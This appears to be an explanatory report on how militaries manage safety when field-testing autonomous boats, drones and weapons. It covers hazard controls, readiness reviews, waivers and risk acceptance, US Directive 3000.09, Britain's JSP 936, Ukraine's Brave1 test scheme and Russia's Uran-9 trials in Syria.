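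Code analysis works poorly for neural networks because the code that runs a network may be short and free of errors while the dangerous behaviour comes from millions of trained numbers that no reviewer can read. Green told a defence industry conference in 2023 that the standard had no guidance on machine learning. Testing cannot make up for this either. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022), a safety study of an imagined flight test, notes that traditional verification of an autonomous control system may take hundreds of billions of hours of testing, and relies on a run-time monitor instead.

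### Choosing controls

The Department of Defense ranks safety controls from most to least effective. The most effective is a design that removes the hazard, followed by a design change that makes the accident rarer or milder, a device that interrupts it, and a warning. Procedures, training and protective equipment rank last, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone for hazards that could kill or maim. This is hard on a test range, because many familiar precautions are procedures that somebody has to remember.

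An exclusion distance keeps people far enough from a boat under test that the team can stop it before it reaches them. Suppose the boat runs at 30 knots, or about 15 metres a second. If the operator takes five seconds to notice a wrong turn and press stop, the boat covers 75 metres. If it then slows steadily to a stop over ten seconds, it covers another 75. A limit of 150 metres leaves no margin, and it assumes that the stop command works. If the command fails, a boat with two hours of fuel at that speed can reach anyone within 60 nautical miles. An exclusion distance also fails when a yacht drifts into the area and nobody is watching that side.

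A geofence is a boundary that the software may not steer the boat across. It depends on accurate position data, so jammed or false satellite signals can defeat it, as can a mistyped coordinate. The team has to set it at least the boat's stopping distance inside the real boundary. If the fence is part of the program that steers the boat, a crash of that program also disables the fence.

Chase boats and safety pilots put a person close enough to intervene, but also close to the hazard. Their interventions can also limit the data the team collects. *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported an example from Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. DARPA's dogfighting software had beaten a human pilot in simulation, but when DARPA put it in a real aircraft with a test pilot on board, many of the novel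 manoeuvres that had excited its developers led the pilots to switch it off. The pilots were right to be cautious, but a test stopped at the first unfamiliar manoeuvre cannot show whether that manoeuvre was dangerous.

Whoever supervises the boat must know whether it is steering itself, obeying a remote operator or standing by. A display can mislead them by showing the mode the operator requested instead of the mode the boat is in, or by still showing the last report after the radio link drops. Under the standard, a display that calls for an immediate safety action counts as category 2 software, so the developer should test it as rigorously as the steering.

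### Stopping the machine

An independent stop command should have its own radio, antenna and power supply, and should cut the fuel or ignition directly. A stop button that relies on the autonomy computer is useless when that computer is the problem. Ordinary ground links to aircraft also become unreliable beyond the radio horizon, typically 40 to 60 kilometres away. Teams can instead make the vehicle stop when it no longer receives a signal to continue. This protects people if the radio fails, but every brief dropout ends a run, and engineers who have lost three runs in a morning will want to lengthen the delay between losing the signal and stopping. Stopping can also create a hazard, such as when a disabled boat blocks a shipping lane.

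An aircraft cannot stop in midair, so ranges use flight termination. A separate receiver shuts down the engine or forces the aircraft into a dive, and the aircraft comes down inside an area the range has cleared. Range authorities require rapid, fail-safe termination if the links degrade too far. The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) gives American ranges a shared standard for uncrewed aircraft. Termination protects people outside the cleared area but not anyone who has wandered into it. A false signal can also destroy a working aircraft, and a small drone may not have room for the equipment.

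A physical interlock breaks a circuit so that the engine cannot turn or the weapon cannot fire, whatever the software commands. It fails if someone forgets to set it, if it breaks the wrong circuit, or if a technician bypasses it for a bench test and leaves the bypass in place. Inert ammunition does not explode, but the projectile can still kill. Crews can also load a live round by mistake, so live and inert stocks need separate storage and obvious markings.

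The last precaution is to add vehicles and weapons one step at a time. With two boats, only one pair can interfere with each other, but there are ten possible pairs with five boats and 435 with thirty. A team that goes from two boats to thirty in a day misses nearly all the interactions it should have watched for. Building up slowly can still miss behaviour that appears only above a certain number of boats, and it does not help an operator who has to stop ten boats but has a button that stops only one.

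These controls can't be relied on until someone has tested them. The Department of Defense requires programmes to check that each control is in place and that it works. For a stop command, that means sending it at the quay and again at sea, at full speed and at maximum radio range.

### A boat under tow

Suppose a drone boat's autonomy switches on while a support boat is towing it back to harbour. The hazard is real, as a support boat capsized while towing a drone boat off California in June 2025. The ratings below apply the standard's tables to an imagined programme.

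The towed boat surges forward and out to one side. The line, which had been pulling from straight astern, now pulls the support boat sideways and can roll it over with its crew aboard. Someone could drown, so the severity is catastrophic. This could happen if, for example, an operator ashore selects the wrong boat on a screen, or the computer restarts after a power dip and resumes its last mission. If the only control is an instruction not to engage the autonomy during a tow, and the team tows often, "occasional" is a fair probability rating. That makes the risk 1C, or High.

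The team could add a remote software lock that blocks the console from starting the autonomy once the operator marks the boat as under tow. This prevents a mistaken click from starting it, and nobody has to board the boat to set the lock. The lock may not protect against a command from a second console, a restart that clears the tow setting, or a fault in the engine controller. The crew of the support boat also can't see whether the lock is on. They have no time to react if it fails, so the lock belongs in category 1, and the team can claim the lower rating of 1D, or Serious, only if the developer has done the full software analysis.

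A physical switch that disconnects the engine's drive on the towed boat protects against all of those faults, whatever the source of the command. The tow crew can check the switch by looking at it and take the key with them. However, someone has to climb aboard to turn it off and will sometimes forget. Someone also has to turn it back on, and is then standing on a boat that can move. The switch must disconnect the drive itself, because cutting power only to the autonomy computer might leave the engine running at its last throttle setting.

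| Control | Rating | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the operator | 1C | High |
| Software lock, fully analysed | 1D | Serious |
| Physical switch | 1D | Serious |
| Both, failing independently | 1E at best | Medium |
| Carrying the boat on a ship's deck | F | Eliminated |

The lock and the switch have the same rating in the matrix, but they protect against different failures, so the team should want both. If the crew forgets the switch on one tow in 1,000 and the lock fails on one in 1,000, both fail together on about one tow in a million, provided the two failures are unrelated. But if one hurried sailor sets the switch and then radios the shore to set the lock, he may well skip both on the same tow, and the combined rate is then much closer to one in 1,000. Lifting the boat onto a deck eliminates the towing hazard, but the crane needs its own hazard assessment.

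Collision avoidance can make a tow more dangerous. The towed boat's sensors detect the support boat as a vessel dead ahead and far too close. Turning hard or reversing the engine would be the right response in open water, but during a tow, the turn drags the support boat's stern sideways and the reversal jerks the line tight. Preventing the engine from driving the boat until the line is off is safer than telling the software to ignore the support boat, because if the line broke, the autonomous boat might run the support boat down.

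Other autonomous boats nearby could steer into the tow line. Their radar may show two vessels 50 metres apart with clear water between them, and a rule that steers for the widest gap will send them between the two. The software needs to recognise a tow, or the team needs to keep other boats well clear of one.

A tracking record lists the remaining risks, their ratings, the controls and the proof that the controls work. An official must accept each risk before the trial exposes anyone to it. If the risk is Serious or High, a representative of the people exposed must also agree, which in a trial is the command responsible for them. The support boat's crew would therefore have someone to object on their behalf, but a family on a passing yacht would not.

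### Lighter rules for small, cheap systems

Many of these precautions began with crewed aircraft and ships, where a failure could kill the people on board. *Safe and Effective*, a March 2025 CNAS report by Wallin, recommends that the Pentagon broaden its test safety policies to account for AI-enabled and autonomous systems and so make testing more efficient. It argues that even a large uncrewed system, whose failure may still be costly, poses a different risk to human life from a crewed one. The case is stronger for small, cheap systems, because losing one also costs little.

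Lighter safety rules could speed up testing considerably. DOT&E lists range safety, along with security, cost and logistics, among the constraints on live testing. If full precautions limit a team to one run a day, it needs about ten months to collect the 299 failure-free runs that support a 1% upper bound on the failure rate, compared with about a month at ten runs a day. Lighter rules could therefore give the eventual users a better-tested boat. At the report's launch, Wallin complained more broadly that the Pentagon loses time by "lumping everything together" instead of asking what makes each system different.

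Taking the crew off a boat does not protect the people around it. A two-tonne boat at 30 knots has as much kinetic energy as a 1.5-tonne car at about 60 kilometres an hour, and a $50,000 boat will hit a swimmer as hard as a $5 million boat of the same weight and speed. Cheap systems also make more outings. If each outing has a one in 10,000 chance of injuring a bystander, the chance of at least one injury is about 0.5% over 50 outings and about 39% over 5,000. Cheap systems are also more likely to operate in groups, and in a second report in May 2025, CNAS treated interactions between autonomous systems as a further source of danger.

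The existing matrix already makes part of the distinction that CNAS wants. It rates the loss of an $80,000 drone over an empty desert as negligible in severity, so the risk can never exceed Medium, however often such losses happen. If a drone could kill someone, the severity is catastrophic regardless of the drone's price. The sensible reform is to drop precautions that protect only the vehicle and keep the ones that protect people. A team could then crash any number of cheap drones over empty ground, but it would still need a tested stop command and a clear area before flying one near a road.

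It is less certain whether officials would draw the line there. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned at the same launch that competition with China could lead the military to cut testing short. Programme managers who were short of time would be tempted to apply a rule written for small drones over a desert to a larger boat on a busier stretch of water.

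## The readiness review and the decision to proceed

At a readiness review, officials check whether a system meets its entrance criteria, the conditions required before a given trial, and decide whether the trial may begin. By then the test team has collected its evidence and listed the remaining hazards. The officials judge whether the evidence is sufficient and the hazards are acceptable for that particular trial, with a specific version of the software on a specific stretch of water.

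### Developmental and operational reviews

American programmes hold a test readiness review before developmental tests and a different kind of review before operational tests. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, DAU's guide to the Pentagon's standard route for large purchases, lists the test readiness review among a programme's technical reviews. Engineers use the review to check that the test can safely produce useful data, so a system with known faults can pass.

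The standard is higher before an operational test, which ties up ordinary users and independent testers and may decide whether the military buys the system. DAU says every part of the department must have a process for reviewing readiness and carry it out before any operational test. According to *Operational Test Readiness Review*, a page on the defence purchasing reference site AcqNotes, officials examine the results of developmental testing, progress on the key technical measures in the test plan, and the effect of any waivers. They also check that developmental testing has dealt with the known technical risks and that the system meets the entrance criteria. Before a system's initial operational test, the service's acquisition executive, its most senior purchasing official, makes the final decision on whether the system is ready.

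The Department of the Air Force's manual on test readiness makes certification a continuous process, so the final meeting should bring few surprises. For certain programmes under Pentagon test oversight, the department's test instruction requires the headquarters test staff, rather than the programme office, to write the assessment of whether developmental testing was sufficient. The headquarters test director approves it. The staff still get their information from the programme's own testers, so they may not learn of a fault that those testers left out.

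The readiness review for an early experiment with a prototype boat may be just a meeting between a test director, a range safety officer and a lead engineer. They still need answers to most of the questions that reviewers would ask before an operational test.

### From the papers to the decision

Suppose a team plans to send ten unarmed autonomous boats out together for the first time, with two crewed support boats nearby. A week or two before the review, the team sends the reviewers its papers, including the test plan, the results so far, the hazard record, the list of open faults and a description of the exact hardware and software on each boat. The reviewers need that time because, if they first see the fault list on a slide, they can do little more than ask the presenter whether any of the faults matter.

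Two people would apply a good entrance criterion in the same way. For example, "The stop command has worked 20 times in a row on each boat, at full speed and maximum radio range" is a better criterion than "The stop command is reliable", which people could interpret differently. The team should write its criteria months ahead, before anybody knows which will be inconvenient.

Every complicated system has open faults when it comes up for review, so the reviewers have to sort them by consequence. A camera that restarts in hot weather may be tolerable if the radar alone can keep the boats apart. For each fault, the reviewers need to know its cause, whether it could recur during this trial, and what would protect people if it did. Unexplained faults are the most troublesome because nobody knows which conditions trigger them.

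Before the review, the team freezes the configuration, meaning it stops changing the boats and their software. For an AI system, the freeze has to cover the trained model, its settings, the charts and the operator's console as well as the code. If nine boats carry this week's model and the tenth carries last week's, the team is testing a mixture it has never simulated. Because of the freeze, engineers may have to leave a known bug in place. If they decide they must fix it, they should repeat the regression tests and go back to the reviewers.

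The operators must have trained on the frozen version and with as many boats as the trial will use, because someone who can supervise two boats may be unable to follow ten. Reviewers also compare the test plan with the safety release. A release that covers four boats in daylight does not cover a test with ten at dusk.

The officials can then let the trial go ahead, let it go ahead with limits, or tell the team to wait. Typical limits are fewer boats, lower speeds, calmer water or a greater distance from people. The record should name who is allowed to lift them, because otherwise an engineer on the quay might do so when the day is going well. A decision to wait is most useful when the officials state what evidence would change it.

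### Waivers and risk acceptance

A waiver lets a trial proceed even though the system has not met a criterion. Risk acceptance is a named official's signed decision to proceed with a known hazard. One gap can require both. For example, if the team has not tested the stop command on two of the boats, it needs a waiver for the missing test, and an official must also accept the risk that the command will fail at sea.

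Whether officials can waive a requirement depends on where it came from. The Department of the Navy's purchasing instruction, *SECNAVINST 5000.2G* (2022), allows them to waive a legal requirement only through procedures provided in the law itself. A test director may be able to drop a local limit on wave height, but not a test that Congress has ordered.

The level of risk determines who can accept it. Under long-standing Pentagon policy, the programme manager can accept a Low or Medium risk. A Serious risk goes to the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes, and a High risk goes to the service's acquisition executive. Senior officials know more about how a delay would affect the service but less about the boat, and they depend on a summary that the programme wrote.

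Navy programmes have not always followed these rules. The DoD Inspector General's *Space and Naval Warfare Systems Command and Overall Navy Needs to Improve* (2015), the third audit in a series, summarised how the Navy had handled waivers and postponed test requirements across nine programmes. The audit found that managers at the Naval Air Systems Command had not requested waivers for two programmes that fell short of the criteria for initial operational testing, and reported that the Space and Naval Warfare Systems Command planned clearer guidance on the waiver process. These findings are more than a decade old, and the Navy has since replaced the instruction then in force. The *Test Execution Handbook* (2023) of OPTEVFOR, the Navy's operational test force, now includes a procedure for handling unmet criteria, in a section on "certification exceptions".

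The official who accepts a risk is often also responsible for the schedule. A programme manager, for example, has to deliver on time and can also accept Low and Medium risks. There is a reasonable case for this, since somebody has to weigh the harm from a late system against the harm from an accident, and a safety officer with no delivery date has little reason to approve anything. But a delay will certainly affect the manager, whereas an accident may never happen and would mostly hurt other people.

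The manager's staff usually propose the risk rating as well. If they change the probability of a critical hazard from "occasional" to "remote", the risk falls from Serious to Medium, and the manager can sign for it without asking a superior or the people exposed. The manager can do the same for a hazard that could kill someone if the team rates it "improbable". An outside check on the rating is therefore more useful than another signature.

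The Pentagon's new organisation for autonomous systems may bring the roles closer together. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a legal briefing on the drive described earlier, identifies one small Pentagon office as the body to watch for both technology development and developmental testing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also told that office to design a purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. A separate task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. Each body would have an interest in the result of its own tests, unless an outsider can stop a trial.

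Hegseth has also changed the incentives for officials who approve counter-drone equipment. In a September 2026 memo, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reported that officials must sign an explanation for every request they reject and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a November version requires officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". The memo covers approvals to buy and use counter-drone systems, and does not mention readiness reviews for trials. It makes sense to record the risk of delay, since delay leaves bases exposed to drones, but if only refusals need a written defence, a tired official has a reason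 to approve requests.

The September memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. That saves time when the hardware and software stay the same. For an AI system, the rule is safe only if officials treat retraining a model as a material change.

### Extra approval for autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets further requirements for weapons. Its testing rules apply to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Both need realistic developmental and operational tests, whichever purchasing route the programme uses, and testers must analyse unexpected behaviour. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts. They must also show that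 it completes an attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, breaks off or requests operator input.

The directive's aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It sets no maximum failure rate, so the officials who review each weapon have considerable discretion.

The three senior officials who must approve an autonomous weapon review it twice, before formal development and again before fielding. At the first review, they examine the design and plans to verify that people will be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, that the design accounts for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target, and that the programme has a plan for realistic testing. They also need a preliminary legal review. By the second review, tests must have assessed the weapon's reliability in realistic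 conditions, including enemy action, and confirmed that engineers can reprogram it quickly. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, and the programme must have a way to notice changes in the weapon's surroundings or data that could cause failures. The legal review must also be complete.

Neither approval authorises a field trial. The Department of Defense defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, and excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Formal development starts at a decision point called Milestone B for the largest programmes, and after the preliminary design review for others. A team could therefore test an armed prototype on a range before the senior officials have reviewed it, if the range and safety authorities agree.

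Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles and drones
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects
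- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for instance by jamming a drone's radio

The exempt weapons still have to meet the testing rules. The directive does not apply at all to mines, cyber tools, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or unarmed platforms such as the ten boats.

These exemptions depend partly on how the military intends to use a weapon. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 commentary in Just Security, gives the example of the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, but in practice an operator makes the final decision, so it works as a semi-autonomous weapon. The commentary also gives a hypothetical example in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation, but the tanks scatter before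 the drones arrive. An operator selected the formation, but whether the drones may then hunt for the individual tanks is uncertain. Trials against stationary targets would not raise this question, so testers should include targets that split up.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews if there is an urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's testing section, and the directive sets no expiry date for the waiver. An approved weapon needs new reviews if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the original approval. A minor software update would not normally do that, so the senior officials will see few of the changes that a readiness review has to consider.

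The 2023 edition appears to be the latest public one. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June memorandum mentioned earlier, required an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Just Security still described the update as pending in late July, and no new edition seems to have become public by early December. In the memorandum, President Trump asked for both rigorous testing and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", so the new edition could loosen the reviews, tighten them or do some of each.

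### A decision about ten boats

The ten-boat trial is now four days away, and senior officials are coming to watch. The programme has met three of its four entrance criteria: the frozen software has passed its regression tests, the stop command works on every boat, and the operators have qualified. The fourth is that no steering fault remains unexplained, but on one of the last 40 runs a boat turned hard to port without a command and then recovered, and the logs do not show why.

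The programme can send out all ten boats as planned. It can send out two, with every crewed boat well beyond stopping distance, and run the ten-boat trial later. Or it can postpone the whole event for three weeks. To compare these choices, the team needs some estimates, all invented here:

- Each boat has a 2.5% chance of making the wrong turn on an outing, as in the last 40 runs, and the boats fail independently.
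- With ten boats and the support crews close by, a wrong turn has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident. With two boats and the crews kept away, the chance is 1%.
- A serious accident costs $20 million, including an allowance for death or injury.
- The smaller trial costs an extra $150,000, mostly for a second day on the range. Postponing costs $300,000 in fees, idle staff and the lost visit.
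- The engineers find and fix the fault before ten boats sail at the later date.

With ten boats, the chance of at least one wrong turn is 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%. A tenth of those turns lead to an accident, so the chance of an accident is about 2.2%.

| Choice | Chance of a serious accident | Expected accident cost | Other cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten boats now | 2.2% | $447,000 | $0 | $447,000 |
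| Two boats now, ten later | 0.05% | $10,000 | $150,000 | $160,000 |
| Postpone | 0% | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |

The two-boat trial is the cheapest choice by a wide margin. But the 2.5% comes from a single event, and one wrong turn in 40 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 11%. The answer changes within that range:

| Chance of a wrong turn, per boat | Ten boats now | Two boats now | Postpone |
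|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| 0.8% | $154,000 | $153,000 | $300,000 |
| 2.5% | $447,000 | $160,000 | $300,000 |
| 11% | $1,376,000 | $192,000 | $300,000 |

Whether all ten boats should sail therefore depends on the fault rate. Below about 0.8%, the full trial is cheapest. A manager who wants it to go ahead can justify it simply by calling the wrong turn a glitch and assuming a rate of 0.1%. But to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.8%, the team would need about 590 runs with no second wrong turn, and it has 40 runs and four days. Finding the cause would settle the question faster, which is why the criterion requires an explanation as well as a low count.

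A compromise can be worse than either alternative. If the team sends five boats to give the visitors more to see, and leaves the support crews close by, the expected accident cost is about $238,000. The extra range day brings the total to $388,000, which is more than postponing would cost. Most of the benefit of the two-boat trial comes from moving people away.

Postponing is worth the money only if the engineers use the time well. If they have an even chance of finding the fault, and the ten boats sail in three weeks regardless, the expected cost of postponing rises to about $524,000, which is more than the cost of going now.

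If an accident is assumed to cost less than about $7 million, sending ten boats becomes the cheapest choice. A team could reach a figure that low by counting damage to the boats but not harm to the crew. Safety officials have good reason not to decide on expected cost alone, because the people on the support boats bear a risk that saves the programme money.

The risk-acceptance rules also favour the two-boat trial. A 2.2% chance of an accident that could kill someone is a High risk, so the programme manager can't approve the ten-boat trial without the acquisition executive's signature and the agreement of the command responsible for the crews. At the two-boat trial's 0.05%, a team could fairly call the accident "remote", which would make the risk Serious, a level the programme executive officer can accept. The two-boat trial also needs a waiver because the fault is still unexplained. The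 waiver should specify two boats and a minimum distance, and expire at the end of the day.

### Signs of a weak review

Late changes to the criteria deserve suspicion. Suppose the programme rewrites its fourth criterion two days before the visit, from "no unexplained steering fault" to "no repeated steering fault". The boats now meet all four criteria but are no safer. Some late changes are justified, for example when a team discovers that it copied its wave limit from the plan for a smaller boat. The engineers can then give a reason that would hold even if no visit were planned.

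Another bad sign is a fault that the team has closed without finding its cause. Engineers may try to reproduce a boat's wrong turn, see 20 normal runs and close the fault. But a fault that appears on 2.5% of runs has a 60% chance of not appearing in 20 runs. Leaving the fault open and keeping people away from the boats is more honest.

Waivers without an expiry date tend to stay in force after the reasons for them no longer apply. Six months after the two-boat trial, another team may cite its waiver to support a trial with ten boats. Hegseth's September memo includes a better model. When tests point to a low or manageable risk, approvers are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while the remaining paperwork is completed. Someone still has to check what has happened when a time-limited approval expires.

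Poor records make all these problems harder to see. The naval aviation managers who did not request waivers also failed to document clearly what they had done to meet each criterion, so a later reader could not easily tell which criteria had been met and which had been overlooked. A reviewer can also check whether the software version in the test results matches the version on the boats, and whether anyone at the meeting had the authority to refuse. If the officials can't name a result that would have made them wait, they had probably decided to proceed before the meeting.

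## How Britain, Ukraine and other countries decide

Few governments outside the United States publish enough to show how a military AI system moves from the laboratory to a field trial. Britain has published a directive covering all its military AI, Ukraine has advertised a scheme for testing foreign weapons in or near combat, and Australia has released parts of its rules on legal review. The British directive sets out duties in detail but does not describe any actual decisions. Ukraine has more experience of combat trials than almost any other country, but less of its procedure is public.

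### Britain's directive on AI

JSP 936 is the UK Ministry of Defence's rulebook on AI. Its first part, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), binds all the ministry's staff, including its trials units, and covers research at every technology readiness level. The Pentagon's manual on testing AI covers only operational and live fire tests. A British team with an early prototype boat may scale down the paperwork, but the rules already apply to it.

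The ministry admits that it can't yet do everything the directive requires. Its cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still being developed. Teams that can't comply are expected to understand the risk and plan how to comply, so a system may well go to trial before it meets every requirement.

Each of the UK Ministry of Defence's main budget-holding organisations, such as the navy, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure that all its AI projects have suitable checks. When a system passes from its developers to its users, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. Each organisation's board also sends a yearly statement, backed by evidence that auditors can check, to the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants. All the organisations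 had named their officers by the time of the ministry's progress report, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

The directive adds to older safety rules, including those for military aircraft such as the army's accident-prone Watchkeeper drone, but has no readiness review of its own. The people who run trials under those older rules still decide whether a particular boat can sail on a given day.

AI projects with greater ethical risk, which includes the risk of physical harm, need approval at a higher level. Projects with minor or moderate risk are approved within the organisation that runs them. Those with major risk go to a body that oversees all of defence, such as the committee that approves large investments. Those with critical risk go to the Second Permanent Secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. AI that controls the use of force gets special attention.

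Teams must base this rating on the risk that would remain if the safety controls worked as intended. That method is reasonable for a finished system but poor for a first trial. Suppose a boat could hit a swimmer, and the team's main control is a stop command that nobody has tried at sea. The team can rate the risk as moderate by assuming that the command works, and the project then never reaches the senior committee. Outsiders can't tell whether teams assume that untested controls work, because the framework for rating risks is in the directive's second part, which is not public.

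### What a British safety case must show

A safety case is an assurance case used to argue that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. JSP 936 leaves most of a safety case's contents to two older standards, Def Stan 00-056 for whole systems and Def Stan 00-055 for software. The software standard covers machine learning but no other kind of AI, so a team whose boat plans its route by another method may have to work out extra requirements itself.

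The directive also requires evidence that the team has analysed the hazards that AI introduces, including faults in the training data. The team must show that the AI works throughout its operating envelope, including at the edges, and analyse any differences between the test set-up and the system that will go into service. After retraining the AI, the team must test the old behaviour as well as the new.

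The team must also show that the AI behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside the envelope. For example, a boat approved only for clear weather must do something safe when fog arrives, such as slowing down and calling its operator, but it doesn't have to navigate in the fog. The ministry concedes that nobody is likely to identify every such input, and elsewhere it asks only for a suitable response to those a team could reasonably expect.

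The ministry sets no fixed number of tests. The more harm a failure could do, the more confident a team must be. Where AI replaces a person or an older machine, the team may argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. This standard is sensible but can be very hard to meet with trials alone. If human crews had a serious collision on one outing in 10,000, the team would need nearly 30,000 outings without one to show with 95% confidence that an AI-controlled boat was at least as safe. In some applications the uncertainty will be too great, and the directive then forbids the use of AI.

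It is less clear how far these duties apply to the companies that build the systems. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that contracts do not yet set out the duty to monitor AI in service in concrete terms, and that Britain still has no separate route for buying software or AI. The ministry's Defence AI Centre published a practitioners' handbook in 2026, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as an important indication of how the ministry expects suppliers to design their systems and support them with evidence.

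### Ukraine's offer to test foreign weapons

Ukraine's defence ministry admits a new drone or ground robot to service by "codifying" it, which lists it in the military supply catalogue and allows state bodies to buy it. Little is public about the test results behind these decisions. The government also backs Brave1, a technology cluster that was supporting more than 1,500 companies in July 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent.

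That month Brave1 launched "Test in Ukraine", a scheme for companies from allied countries. Desmarais (2025), writing for Euronews, described it as a way to test prototypes on the battlefield. Brave1 made a more modest offer in its own announcement, promising testing grounds with conditions close to combat, advice from the soldiers who use such equipment, and help with joint production (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukrainian defence-tech cluster Brave1 presents platform for testing foreign technologies*, 2025).

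A company first needs a permit. It can then bring its engineers to Ukraine and adjust the product during the tests. Alternatively, a Brave1 spokesperson told DSEI Gateway, it can brief the Ukrainian testers online and have them run the trial and write a report. Soldiers with combat experience recommend changes, and some companies also receive data from use at the front.

The result is more independent if the developer hands the prototype over to the testers, because its engineers aren't there to keep the machine working when something goes wrong. If the engineers attend, they can fix faults much faster, but by the end of the week the testers may have tried five versions of the software, each only briefly.

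Brave1 had received 45 applications by 11 August 2025. Kohanets's *Ukraine’s Brave1 Program Attracts 45 Foreign Firms to Trial Drones* quotes its head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, as saying that companies had "no need to wait months for testing permits". By May 2026 hundreds of foreign companies had applied, according to *Western arms makers are lining up to test their weapons* (2026), a press article reposted by technewsforg33ks. Hrytseniuk said that dozens were running tests, some on the battlefield, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet. These figures come from the organisation that runs the scheme and measure interest and activity. They don't show how many products worked, how many needed major changes or how many the army bought.

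### What combat reveals and what it hides

Jamming is the best reason to try a drone at the front. Peacetime ranges can rarely jam freely, because strong jamming also disrupts civilian aircraft and telephones. Testers can copy a known jammer, but not easily an enemy who studies a new drone for two weeks and then changes frequency to defeat it. A front-line trial also tests the drone with crews who are tired, improvise repairs and use equipment in ways its designers never planned.

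A range trial may also test the drone in a different configuration from the one soldiers use. On a range, having the drone land when it loses its radio signal protects everyone nearby. Under constant jamming, the same drone would land on every mission, so front-line crews need a version that keeps flying without the signal. A good safety record with automatic landing switched on is weak evidence that this version is safe, and jamming can also block a stop command.

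Combat records tend to be least complete for the drones that fail. Suppose crews launch 100 drones and 40 return with their logs, two of which show a guidance fault. The fault rate among the returned drones is 5%, but the other 60 may have been shot down, been jammed or had the same fault, so the true number of faults is anywhere between two and 62. Sending data back by radio during the flight would narrow that range, but jamming can cut the radio link too.

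Nobody controls the conditions either. If drones with new software hit 60% of their targets in a quiet sector, and drones with old software hit 40% in a heavily jammed one, the difference may have nothing to do with the software. Crews in the same sector could draw lots each morning to decide which version to fly, which would make the comparison much fairer with little extra effort. But a commander who believes the new version is better has good reason to refuse when lives depend on the mission.

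### Russia's Uran-9 in Syria

Russia tested its Uran-9 in combat in Syria, an older trial whose results were reported unusually frankly. The Uran-9 is a tracked robot the size of a small tank, armed with a 30 mm cannon and missiles and driven by an operator over radio. At a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018, A. P. Anisimov, a senior researcher at the Russian defence ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute, described its performance. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* summarises his findings.

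Operators could control the robot from only 300 to 500 metres away among low buildings. The designers had intended three kilometres, according to *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018). Operators lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The cannon fired late six times and failed once, and the suspension and rollers were unreliable. The robot couldn't fire accurately on the move because nothing stabilised its weapons or sights. A translated list of the faults on btvtinfo (2019), a blog on armoured vehicles, adds eight problems with the missile launch circuits and two failures of the thermal sight. Anisimov concluded that robots of this kind could not yet do their job in ordinary combat.

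The published findings report 19 losses of control but not the number of missions or hours, so nobody can calculate a rate. They also don't attribute the losses to jamming, and buildings alone can block a radio signal. Bendett, an analyst of Russian robotics, added the caveat "if true" to his discussion of the results.

Most of the Uran-9's faults could have been found before it went into combat. Bendett points out that an official video from the test range had shown the robot firing its cannon only when it was standing still, and that the range was a large open field with a few obstacles. A month in a mock village would probably have exposed the short control range, the weak suspension and the unreliable cannon. The Russian testers seem to have chosen too easy a range. After better range trials, combat would have been needed only to test how the robot performed against a real enemy.

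### Australia, NATO and the secretive states

Under a rule released through a freedom of information request, staff of the Australian Department of Defence must involve the department's lawyers when they study, develop or acquire a new or materially modified weapon, including at every formal decision point. The lawyers must complete a legal review before the weapon enters service. A field trial may take place between two decision points, so the rule doesn't guarantee that a lawyer looks at each trial.

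Australia has also revised its guide to these reviews. The *AWS Legal Review Series*, a commentary on autonomous weapons from West Point's Lieber Institute, describes a review in three stages. Lawyers first tell the designers what the law requires, then decide, before the weapon is used, whether it is lawful, and finally monitor whether it stays lawful in service. Early advice lets designers build in limits, such as where a weapon may search for targets, while doing so is still cheap.

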